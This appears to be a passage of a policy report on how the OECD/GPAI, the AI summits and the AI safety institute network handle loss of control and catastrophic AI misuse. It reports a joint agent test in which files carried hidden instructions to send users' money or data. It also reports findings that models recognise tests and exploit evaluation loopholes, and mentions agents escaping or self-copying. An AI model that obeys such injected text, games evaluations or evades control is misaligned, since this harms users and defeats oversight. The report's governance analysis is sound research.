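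The Plenary decides by consensus, so one government can stop it from adding a subject to the programme. By 2026 the partnership had 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Members would probably agree to add climate or jobs more easily than a subject on which the OECD's own experts were split.

The merger was an opportunity to look for missing subjects. The concept note put the number of groups at ten, four from GPAI and six from the OECD, and directed the secretariat to assess them with the Steering Group and make any adjustment the merger required. It gave the example, in parentheses, of identifying "gaps and duplication", but did not define a gap or require the secretariat to publish its findings. It required only an update to the Plenary on the experts' work before the end of 2024.

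The groups' coverage would have been measured against the ten risks that AI Futures had chosen in a report that was then still a draft. Some of these risks clearly matched one of the ten groups. Surveillance belonged with data and privacy, for example, and incidents in critical systems with the incidents group. Cyber attacks and misaligned objectives fell only to AI Futures itself and the very broad group on risk and accountability.

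### The ten groups after 2024

All ten groups' themes remain on the OECD's AI website, though "compute and climate" is now "compute and the environment". The site has added three themes: generative AI, health, and AI in government. None of the three is about loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Data governance and "data and privacy" are still listed separately, so if the review identified that overlap, the OECD did not combine them into one theme.

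A group listed on the menu may no longer meet. The OECD now says that its more than 500 experts sit in working groups "aligned with GPAI's programme of work", so the programme is a better guide to their current work than the old titles. There are signs of work on several of the themes. The OECD had launched its AI index by February 2026, and that month it held an event with the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, on making national incident-reporting systems compatible.

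AI Futures is the most important of the ten expert groups to follow. It met in November 2024, straight after the partnership's plenary meeting, to discuss projects for the next year. Yuko Harayama, who headed GPAI's Tokyo centre, presented three proposals: a study of AI agents, a search for "red lines" in high-risk industries, and a collection of methods for designing safe AI. The red lines were to be limits that were technically achievable and acceptable to governments. The OECD (2025) reports that members thought the group's strength was in building scenarios, and that the discussion settled on how AI capabilities might develop and affect particular sectors.

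At the same meeting, members discussed a survey about thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which developers or governments would have to act. 166 of the OECD's experts had answered it, and a public consultation added 45 participants. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but not on what should happen when a model crosses one. This is some of the most relevant work the network did, since thresholds are among the main tools for dealing with both loss of control and catastrophic misuse, though the survey covered thresholds in general.

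In March 2025 the group turned to two detailed studies, one on capability scenarios and one on agents. The study of agents was to compare definitions and collect examples. Rossi listed the risks of agents as unfairness, poor alignment with human values, over-reliance and bias. Participants also worried that AI might disregard human instructions, which is close to the core of loss of control, but the OECD (2025) summary treats this as a question of whether the user or the developer should be liable. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson also treated the OpenAI incident as a question of liability the following year.

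The capability study had a related gap. Its four scenarios ranged from a plateau to transformative progress. Several experts objected that the future would also depend on systems' alignment and agency, while others warned that too many variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare. One proposal was to start with technical capabilities and consider the rest in later work. On 3 February 2026 the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, which offers four scenarios as a baseline for studying later effects. The paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a notice in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. This was useful to another body's assessment of severe risks, but it was not an assessment of those risks by the OECD.

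The website lists no official meeting of AI Futures after March 2025. The group's work on agents continued in some form, since Rossi and OECD staff later wrote a post on the subject with Vincent Corruble, who co-wrote SAFE's map of AI risks.

The partnership's ministers could have changed course when the Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs, from Singapore and Korea, listed the projects ministers wanted to prioritise: data on AI policy, computing capacity and investment; wider use of company reporting; analysis of new developments, including agents; more open-source tools for trustworthy AI; a policy toolkit for governments; and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors. GPAI (2026) describes the partnership's mission as AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the summary does not mention loss of control, weapons or any other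 form of mass harm.

That meeting took place before the OpenAI incident, so its silence isn't evidence of how ministers reacted to it. But the meeting came more than two years after Bletchley, and after governments had read two editions of an international report on the most severe risks. The text was also only a summary by co-chairs, which doesn't commit the other governments. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration by ministers after the one they adopted in Belgrade in December 2024.

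The programme does leave room for these risks. On 8 December 2026 the partnership is due to hold a 90-minute workshop on how outsiders can verify that an AI system is safe. The speakers include Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, and Kyungho Song of Korea's AI safety institute, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*. The session could as easily cover certificates for medical software as agents that escape their tests, because the announcement mentions neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse.

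### Counting incidents and asking companies

Two other parts of the OECD's work might make up for the lack of an owner. The first is its incidents monitor, which collects incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it could have. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in New Delhi that incidents and hazards reported in the media had risen from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025.

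These totals measure what journalists report. Some of the increase must reflect the spread of AI, and some may reflect greater interest from the press. The monthly totals also count a fake video the same as an agent that breaks into another company. Above all, they omit incidents that stay out of the news, such as when a developer catches an escaping agent and tells nobody, or a company quietly blocks a customer who is asking about pathogens. Those near misses would be the most useful evidence about both loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

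The monitor suits loss of control better than biological misuse. Agents escape in small ways before large ones, and people can learn from a series of minor failures, as airlines do, but nobody should wait for a series of biological attacks to learn from. The monitor recorded the OpenAI incident, so news of the escape case would very probably reach the OECD, but the Plenary would not have to discuss it.

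The second possible substitute is company reporting. In October 2023 the G7, through its Hiroshima process, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is unusually direct about severe risks. It asks developers to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI could lower barriers for non-state groups. It also covers offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. The item on non-state groups describes the weapon case almost exactly, and self-copying is one of the clearest routes to loss of control.

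The OECD runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow the code. It says the reports will make companies' measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare. A government could use them to see whether one developer tests for biological misuse more thoroughly than another. In September 2025 the OECD published a paper on what the first responses showed. The ministers called in New Delhi for wider participation, which suggests that they value the reporting.

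But companies choose whether to take part, and the firm with the weakest safeguards has the least reason to describe them. The reports also cover a company's usual practices, so an escape does not trigger a new report. Even a report that admitted to poor containment would not oblige anyone to respond. Companies may value the framework for other reasons. In July 2026 Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a business software company, wrote on the OECD site about how the framework could reduce fragmentation in AI governance, which would help firms that face many sets of rules.

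The code therefore passes the first check more clearly than anything else the OECD handles, but it assigns the task to developers. The reporting framework would have an owner only if a standing group read the answers on weapons and self-copying, identified where they fall short, and reported its findings to the Plenary.

### A larger list and a better channel

The merger raised the answer to the fourth check from "partly" to "yes", because a paper in the official programme now goes before a body that controls a budget and must decide whether to approve the paper. The answers to the other three checks stay at "partly" for AI Futures, the strongest candidate. Its founding note covers both risks in broad terms, and the group may study them if it chooses. Its main report devotes a tenth of its list of risks to cyber threats and another tenth to misalignment, but the list does not include biological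 misuse. After the merger there are more groups, with a better channel to governments, but none is responsible for either risk.

If the weapon case happened now, the partnership would be even less prepared than in the escape case. The incidents monitor would record an attack once the press reported it, and the developer might have described its safeguards in a Hiroshima report. The Plenary could ask experts to study what went wrong if no member objected, but no group would already have been following the problem.

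Two causes of this outcome have better support in the record than the age of the mandate or division by theme. The experts disagreed about how much attention to give AGI, including the risk of losing control of it, and the group's leaders proposed saving formal publications for subjects with broad agreement. Members also expected AI safety institutes to cover some of the same ground, which would be a good reason to hold back if the institutes, or the summits that led to them, had taken on that work. The mandate's age cannot explain the outcome, because governments approved the concept note nearly eight months after Bletchley and ministers reviewed their priorities again in 2026. Division by theme does not fully explain it either, because AI Futures was defined by a time horizon and its members included many of the people best placed to study both risks.

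## The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government chose to focus the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on loss of control and on misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The declaration that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk".

### Bletchley and Seoul

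The UK government explained its choice in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants. It accepted that AI also brings misinformation, discrimination and perhaps mass automation, but thought existing international processes could deal with those best, citing the work of the OECD and GPAI. This roughly divided the work between the summits, which took the severe risks, and the older bodies, which took the rest. Nobody wrote this division into a mandate, so it would last only as long as later hosts kept to it.

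The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists roundtables on misuse, loss of control, unpredictable leaps in capability, and AI's effects on society. In the chair's statement afterwards, the UK government reported that participants found the first three subjects "particularly pressing".

The 28 countries present, including China, and the EU then agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and resolved to identify shared risks, build up evidence and meet again in 2024. They did not create a working group or a secretariat to do any of this.

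Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, with safety, innovation and inclusivity as its priorities. Although safety was only one of the three, the ministers described the severe risks more precisely than anyone did at the other summits, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The table compares its wording with that of the Bletchley declaration, the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

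| Summit | Endorsed by | Closest wording to loss of control | Closest wording to catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "intentional misuse", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | the ability "to evade human oversight", including through "autonomous replication and adaptation" | help for "non-state actors" with "chemical or biological weapons" |
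| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "questions of safety" | None; the only specific risks are those to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund | None | "potential security aspects" |

The Seoul ministers came very close to describing both test cases but left out large-scale cyber attack, which had worried governments at Bletchley. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement.

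Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris count is slightly high because one of the six is the name of the Bletchley summit. The counts appear in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

### A promise about thresholds

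The day before the ministers met in Seoul, 16 AI companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed that each leading developer without a published safety framework would publish one before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the frameworks as setting risk thresholds beyond which companies would not release a model. The practice has since spread, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

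Government ministers made a parallel promise to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would work with companies, civil society and academia, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away. They did not name a country to lead the work, a group to draft the proposals or a body to consider them.

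The British government overstated the promise in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where it announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had promised only to try to develop proposals.

The leaders who met in Paris praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but neither their statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. Of the 27 countries that had made the promise, 21 endorsed the Paris text and 25 the New Delhi text. France and India, which hosted or co-chaired both later summits, were among the 27. Because the countries had made the promise jointly, no single minister had to answer for it. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, and the OECD's survey of experts on thresholds addressed some of the same questions, but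 neither declaration contains a proposal, a progress report or a new date.

### Paris and the working group that looked for gaps

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, said in a podcast interview that she and her colleagues had dropped "safety" from the name because it tends to "focus on the risks" and so stops people from being "on the front foot" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*). The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the event's five themes as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

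At France's AI Action Summit, severe risks fell under the theme of trust. The organisers wrote in their press kit that the international community needed to continue the effort to identify and address AI's risks after Bletchley and Seoul. But in the final statement's paragraph on trust, governments committed only to address risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

A separate working group on governance was unusually well placed to notice what was missing. It brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, and met for seven months before the summit. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh, an official at India's IT ministry, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier write that the group mapped AI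 governance to identify "the gaps and overlaps".

In their summary of the map, the co-chairs start from the OECD principles, including the one on robustness, security and safety, which GPAI had never assigned to a group. They also list newer subjects that need attention, such as linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI. They do not mention loss of control or weapons, but they warn that a race between developers could make people lose sight of safety.

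The group then compiled a review of what the main international organisations were doing. But the organisations had described their own work, and the rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify it. Instead of publishing the review, they shared it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials preparing the UN's work on AI. This was scrupulous, but outsiders could not check whether the review identified an organisation responsible for either risk.

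Britain and the United States declined to endorse the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons, and neither refusal put the severe risks back on the agenda. The British government objected that the text was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's implications for national security. The American vice president wanted the discussion to shift towards opportunities and criticised European regulation.

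### Seven working groups in New Delhi

India organised its AI Impact Summit around people, planet and progress, and divided the work among seven groups. Like GPAI's founders, it divided them by theme. The declaration credits them with these results:

| Group | Main outputs |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers; a playbook on workforce development |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
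| Safe and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons; a guidance note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |

Only the working group on safe and trusted AI was an obvious place to discuss loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, and Brazil and Japan provided the co-chairs. Its members were all governments or international organisations, with no companies among them. Singh and colleagues describe its aims as transparency, reliability, public trust, responsible innovation and a fair sharing of benefits.

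The group held an official meeting in Chennai on 11 December 2025. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), had two subjects: whether to create a shared repository for AI safety, and how Global South countries could put AI governance principles into practice. The provisional list of speakers included people from the UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. As at GPAI, the organisers knew people who could have worked on the severe risks.

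In December the proposed repository was called the AI Safety Commons. By February it had become the Trusted AI Commons, and the "safe and trusted" theme appeared in the declaration as "secure and trusted". These changes suggest somebody preferred to avoid the word "safety", though they don't show who or why.

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, describes the Commons as an open collection of tests, benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. The collection also covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year. By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the plan, but the United States had not. The OECD and several partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, invited developers to submit open-source tools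 by the end of March.

Red-teaming tools could help a government find out whether a model gives dangerous biological advice or escapes its restrictions. But the Commons collects what people choose to contribute, so it would have gaps wherever nobody had built an open tool. In the podcast interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran said the group had not obtained enough funding for the Commons to develop its own tools. He hoped that research money would later go to the gaps the Commons revealed.

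Twenty-two countries supported the group's second product, a guidance note on AI governance. The note identifies subjects that a national AI policy should address and lets each country decide how to address them. Ravindran thought almost none of the supporters would have accepted anything more prescriptive.

The companies' promises changed even more than the governments' wording. At Seoul, they had addressed when a company should hold a model back. In New Delhi, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Both commitments are worthwhile, and testing in more languages could expose safeguards that work mainly in English.

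On the four checks, the safe and trusted AI group resembles GPAI's group on responsible AI. Its theme was broad enough to include both risks, and it was free to take them up, but the published accounts of its work do not show that it did. Governments received its proposals and could choose whether to endorse them.

### The report that governments commissioned

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio chairs, is the best evidence that the summits made anyone responsible for these risks. An interim version appeared before Seoul, a full edition before Paris, and a second edition in February 2026, just before New Delhi. The report has continued through changes of host and theme, unlike the promise on thresholds. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

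The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use includes cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, scams and manipulation. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control therefore each have a place in the report's structure, which they did not have in GPAI's four themes. A case that combines the two, such as someone deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent, could still be left out of both chapters, but a single editorial team can deal with that more easily than separate working groups can.

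In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyber operations, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On biological weapons, they described models that could supply expert-level laboratory instructions. They found that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control in their strict sense, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help.

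They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters for both risks because developers rely on tests to learn whether a model will stay within its limits and whether it will help somebody make a weapon. If the model behaves differently under test, the developer may release it with a dangerous capability that nobody has noticed.

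The report clearly passes the first and third checks because it names both risks and surveys the evidence on each at length. It nearly passes the second. Ministers in Seoul resolved to support future reports, and every edition so far has covered both risks, but new editions depend on governments continuing to commission them. The report partly passes the fourth check because governments need not respond to it.

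One reason is that the safety report recommends no policies. This restraint is sensible, since governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the evidence, but it leaves ministers with no proposal to adopt or reject. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, but the governments that read its reports also negotiate under a climate treaty. The safety report feeds into no such negotiations. The summits were the obvious place to take it up, yet neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, although a new edition had come out only weeks before each summit. Recommendations would therefore not be enough unless some body had to consider them.

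### The case for the wider agenda

Some people had objected to the narrow focus before Bletchley began. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* recounts that in July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the term "frontier model" for excluding existing systems from regulation and attention. On this view, a summit on future dangers could help companies avoid questions about products they were already selling.

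A further complaint came from South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Its brief *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has contributed to a system that marginalises many of those countries' priorities. In a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, said AI was probably the last opportunity for countries of the Global South to become rich before they grow old.

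Ravindran made the argument most directly. He thought it was wrong to open the conversation with a tiny probability of human extinction when AI could bring basic health care, schooling and better public services to people who lack them. He also denied that India had abandoned safety, and estimated that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with safety, access, cross-border cooperation and related matters. That category is too broad to settle the dispute, because it would include a session on cheaper computing, and Ravindran himself regards job displacement as a safety issue.

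Later hosts could have kept loss of control and catastrophic misuse on the agenda without treating development as less important. The Seoul summit's agenda included innovation and inclusivity, and it still produced the clearest statement of both risks. Many of the added subjects also had groups working on them elsewhere. GPAI, for example, had been working on jobs and small firms since 2020. A pandemic that began with a model's help would also spread beyond the countries that build models, and those with the weakest health systems would probably suffer most.

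The long list of endorsements in New Delhi is impressive, especially since it includes the United States, China and Russia, but it is less clear how much the endorsing governments conceded. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because everything in it was voluntary. Supporters of a wider agenda were not all satisfied with the results either. *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaigners, calls for social, institutional and legal reform beyond the technical tools that the safe and trusted AI theme emphasised.

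Deliberate choice best explains why the severe risks had no owner at the later summits. The summits had covered these risks from the beginning, so an old mandate cannot explain why they disappeared from the agenda, and people close to both hosts gave reasons for turning away from a focus on risk. It is harder to tell whether anyone wanted governments to stop working on the severe risks altogether. The hosts may have assumed that the AI safety institutes, which had formed a network by then, would continue that work.

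### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates at the UN's meeting on AI governance in July 2026. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to emphasise participation by all countries, including developing ones, and closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. The threats Rösti named that day were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He may have chosen these because he was also speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries concerned with human rights.

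In August the Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction and allocated almost 6 million francs. It chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. A few months earlier, Singh and colleagues had suggested that Switzerland open talks on an institution like CERN that would independently audit AI models for the whole world. Gianotti would know what such an institution needs, but her appointment doesn't mean the government has adopted the idea.

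Ravindran hopes that the Geneva summit will keep the focus on the Global South and commit more resources to carrying out what governments agree. Switzerland could also revive the work on thresholds, since it endorsed the main texts of the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits and the ministers' statement in Seoul.

Governments met again about six months after Bletchley, but the Geneva summit will come 16 months after New Delhi. The OpenAI incident happened during that gap and will be about a year old by the time leaders can discuss it at a summit.

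## The network of AI safety institutes

The OECD's experts, and perhaps the hosts of the later summits, expected AI safety institutes to work on severe risks. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU formed an international network in San Francisco. Unlike the OECD's advisers or the summits' working groups, its members can test advanced models themselves. But in the two years since, they have mostly pooled their testing methods. Their joint work includes some tests of hacking skills, but almost nothing on loss of control or on biological and chemical weapons.

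### Three tracks

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Italy and Germany signed the statement but were not among the members the United States announced that September, while Kenya was added. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. China is not a member.

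In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce quoted the statement at the launch as saying that they would seek "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". This general reference to safety only partly meets the first check.

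The members organised their first meeting into three tracks (European Commission, *Fostering global AI safety*, 2024). Track 1 covered synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), Track 2 covered testing foundation models, and Track 3 covered assessing the risks of advanced systems. Australia and Canada led the writing of a research agenda for Track 1, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test for Track 2, and Korea AISI also lists Japan among the leaders of the testing work. The EU's AI Office coordinated Track 3's founding statement with Britain.

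Track 1 covered misuse, but not on a catastrophic scale. Its main concerns were sexual abuse images, impersonation and fraud. The launch brought new money only for this track, more than $11 million from governments and foundations. These harms were an easy subject for ten governments to start with because they were already widespread and, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* notes, there was broad agreement that AI-generated abuse images are unacceptable.

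Loss of control and catastrophic misuse both fit naturally in Track 3. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participants, repeated over time and reproducible. They recognised that people can misuse advanced systems. They also suggested concentrating on "prioritized risk domains" chosen for their severity or likelihood, but did not name any. They wrote that their work "may" include joint risk assessments, and left each member free to assess risks in its own way.

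At the launch, the clearest responsibility for catastrophic misuse went to a body outside the Network. The Department of Commerce announced a taskforce, led by the US institute, to test models for risks in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear security, as well as cybersecurity. Its members were all American agencies, including the departments of defence, energy and homeland security.

### Three joint tests

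The Network completed three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Test | Led by | Models | Tasks | Closest to the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks in ten languages; cybersecurity | Hacking skills |
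| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two agents for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity, all anonymised | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; cybersecurity | Hacking skills; agents that noticed they were in a simulation |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a trial run. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. When they shared their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to read them. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the other two. The American team, which had put more work into its prompts, scored the model almost ten points higher on reading comprehension than the British team did.

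The members acknowledged that these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but their aim was to compare methods. This is useful groundwork for assessing severe risks too, because a threshold for dangerous capabilities means little if three competent teams can place the same model on different sides of it.

For the second test, the institutes translated 6,000 prompts and checked whether models' safeguards worked equally well in each language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers found errors in the automatic grading, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain also led tests of one model's hacking skills, using 40 practical tasks and 13,000 prompts from France. The members warned readers not to use any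 of the results to judge whether a model was safe to release.

The copy of *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* on the Singapore institute's website lists chemical and biological capabilities among the security subjects for which multilingual tests matter. The version for the Paris summit mentions only cybersecurity. There is no record of who changed the wording or why. Neither version reports a chemical or biological test.

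The third test was the largest and the first to concentrate on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or did not follow the hidden instructions.

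One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. The highest pass rates in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canadian reviewers found that the agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out. The reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve.

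The testers came across the finding closest to loss of control by accident. In English alone, they noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent invented personal details for a social security application, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. Bengio and colleagues describe this weakness in testing, but Seah and colleagues attribute much of it to unrealistic tools, and these agents did not try to hide what they had noticed. The Network took the finding mainly as a reason to design more realistic tests.

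Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, in which two models tackled hacking puzzles. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the text each agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. Faults in the test environment, which can make a dangerous model look harmless, affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. In one case the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

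Two of the three exercises therefore measured skills that could contribute to a large cyber attack. None tested help with biological or chemical weapons, or whether an agent would try to leave its environment, copy itself or avoid being shut down. The way the members chose subjects may partly explain this. Korea AISI's plan for the third test included ranking risks and modelling threats, but the possible subjects were harms across languages and cultures, cybersecurity, and agents. Seah and colleagues then chose fraud and data leaks based on existing research and common problems in actual use. Choosing subjects this way is likely to leave out risks that have rarely or never occurred, however severe they are.

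### A network without "safety" in its name

Britain and the United States, the Network's two most prominent members, renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links this change to a sharper focus on national security. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June the American commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. According to Korea AISI, the Network had no settled leadership from the Paris summit in February until July.

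In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the Network would help the science of evaluation keep pace with AI, and that public trust was vital to people adopting the technology. The trade publication MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

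The United States described its aims more bluntly. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims allow joint work on biological weapons or AI agents that escape human control, but don't call for it.

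Much of the change was in wording. The ten members stayed the same, and the new name describes what they had been doing together since their first test. The Australian government's page *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), first published in July 2025, now attributes the third test to the Network under the new name, which the Network adopted later.

The joint work also changed, though it is harder to say exactly when. Nearly all of it now concerns how to test models, the subject of Track 2, and synthetic content has disappeared from the published agenda. The announcement of the new name does not mention the three tracks, and neither do the Network's accounts of its meetings in San Diego and Seoul, but the members may never have formally closed them.

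Track 3 has lost the most. In 2024 its members agreed that an assessment should connect a model's risks to harm in the real world. In February 2026, the Network listed as an open question, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how what they measure could lead to harm. A test of general knowledge may not need a risk model, since it need not measure any risk, but evaluators can learn little about a severe risk from a score without one.

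### The 2026 guidance

The Network, now known as NAAIMES, published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for independent organisations that test AI models for governments and companies. It explains how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model, and find errors in the results. It builds on a draft that NIST released for public comment, so the American institute has remained influential even though Britain now coordinates the Network.

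The guide covers tests that software can grade automatically. One of its examples of a reason to run a test is to assess the risk that people will misuse a model for cyber attacks, and it advises evaluators to consider threat models when choosing benchmarks. But the members left out the types of test that matter most for the two severe risks:

| Type of test left out | What it could show |
|---|---|
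| Agentic evaluations | Whether an agent is capable of breaking out of its environment |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely it is to try |
| Human uplift studies | Whether a model helps people do something, such as make a weapon, better than an internet search would |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined user can get past the safeguards |

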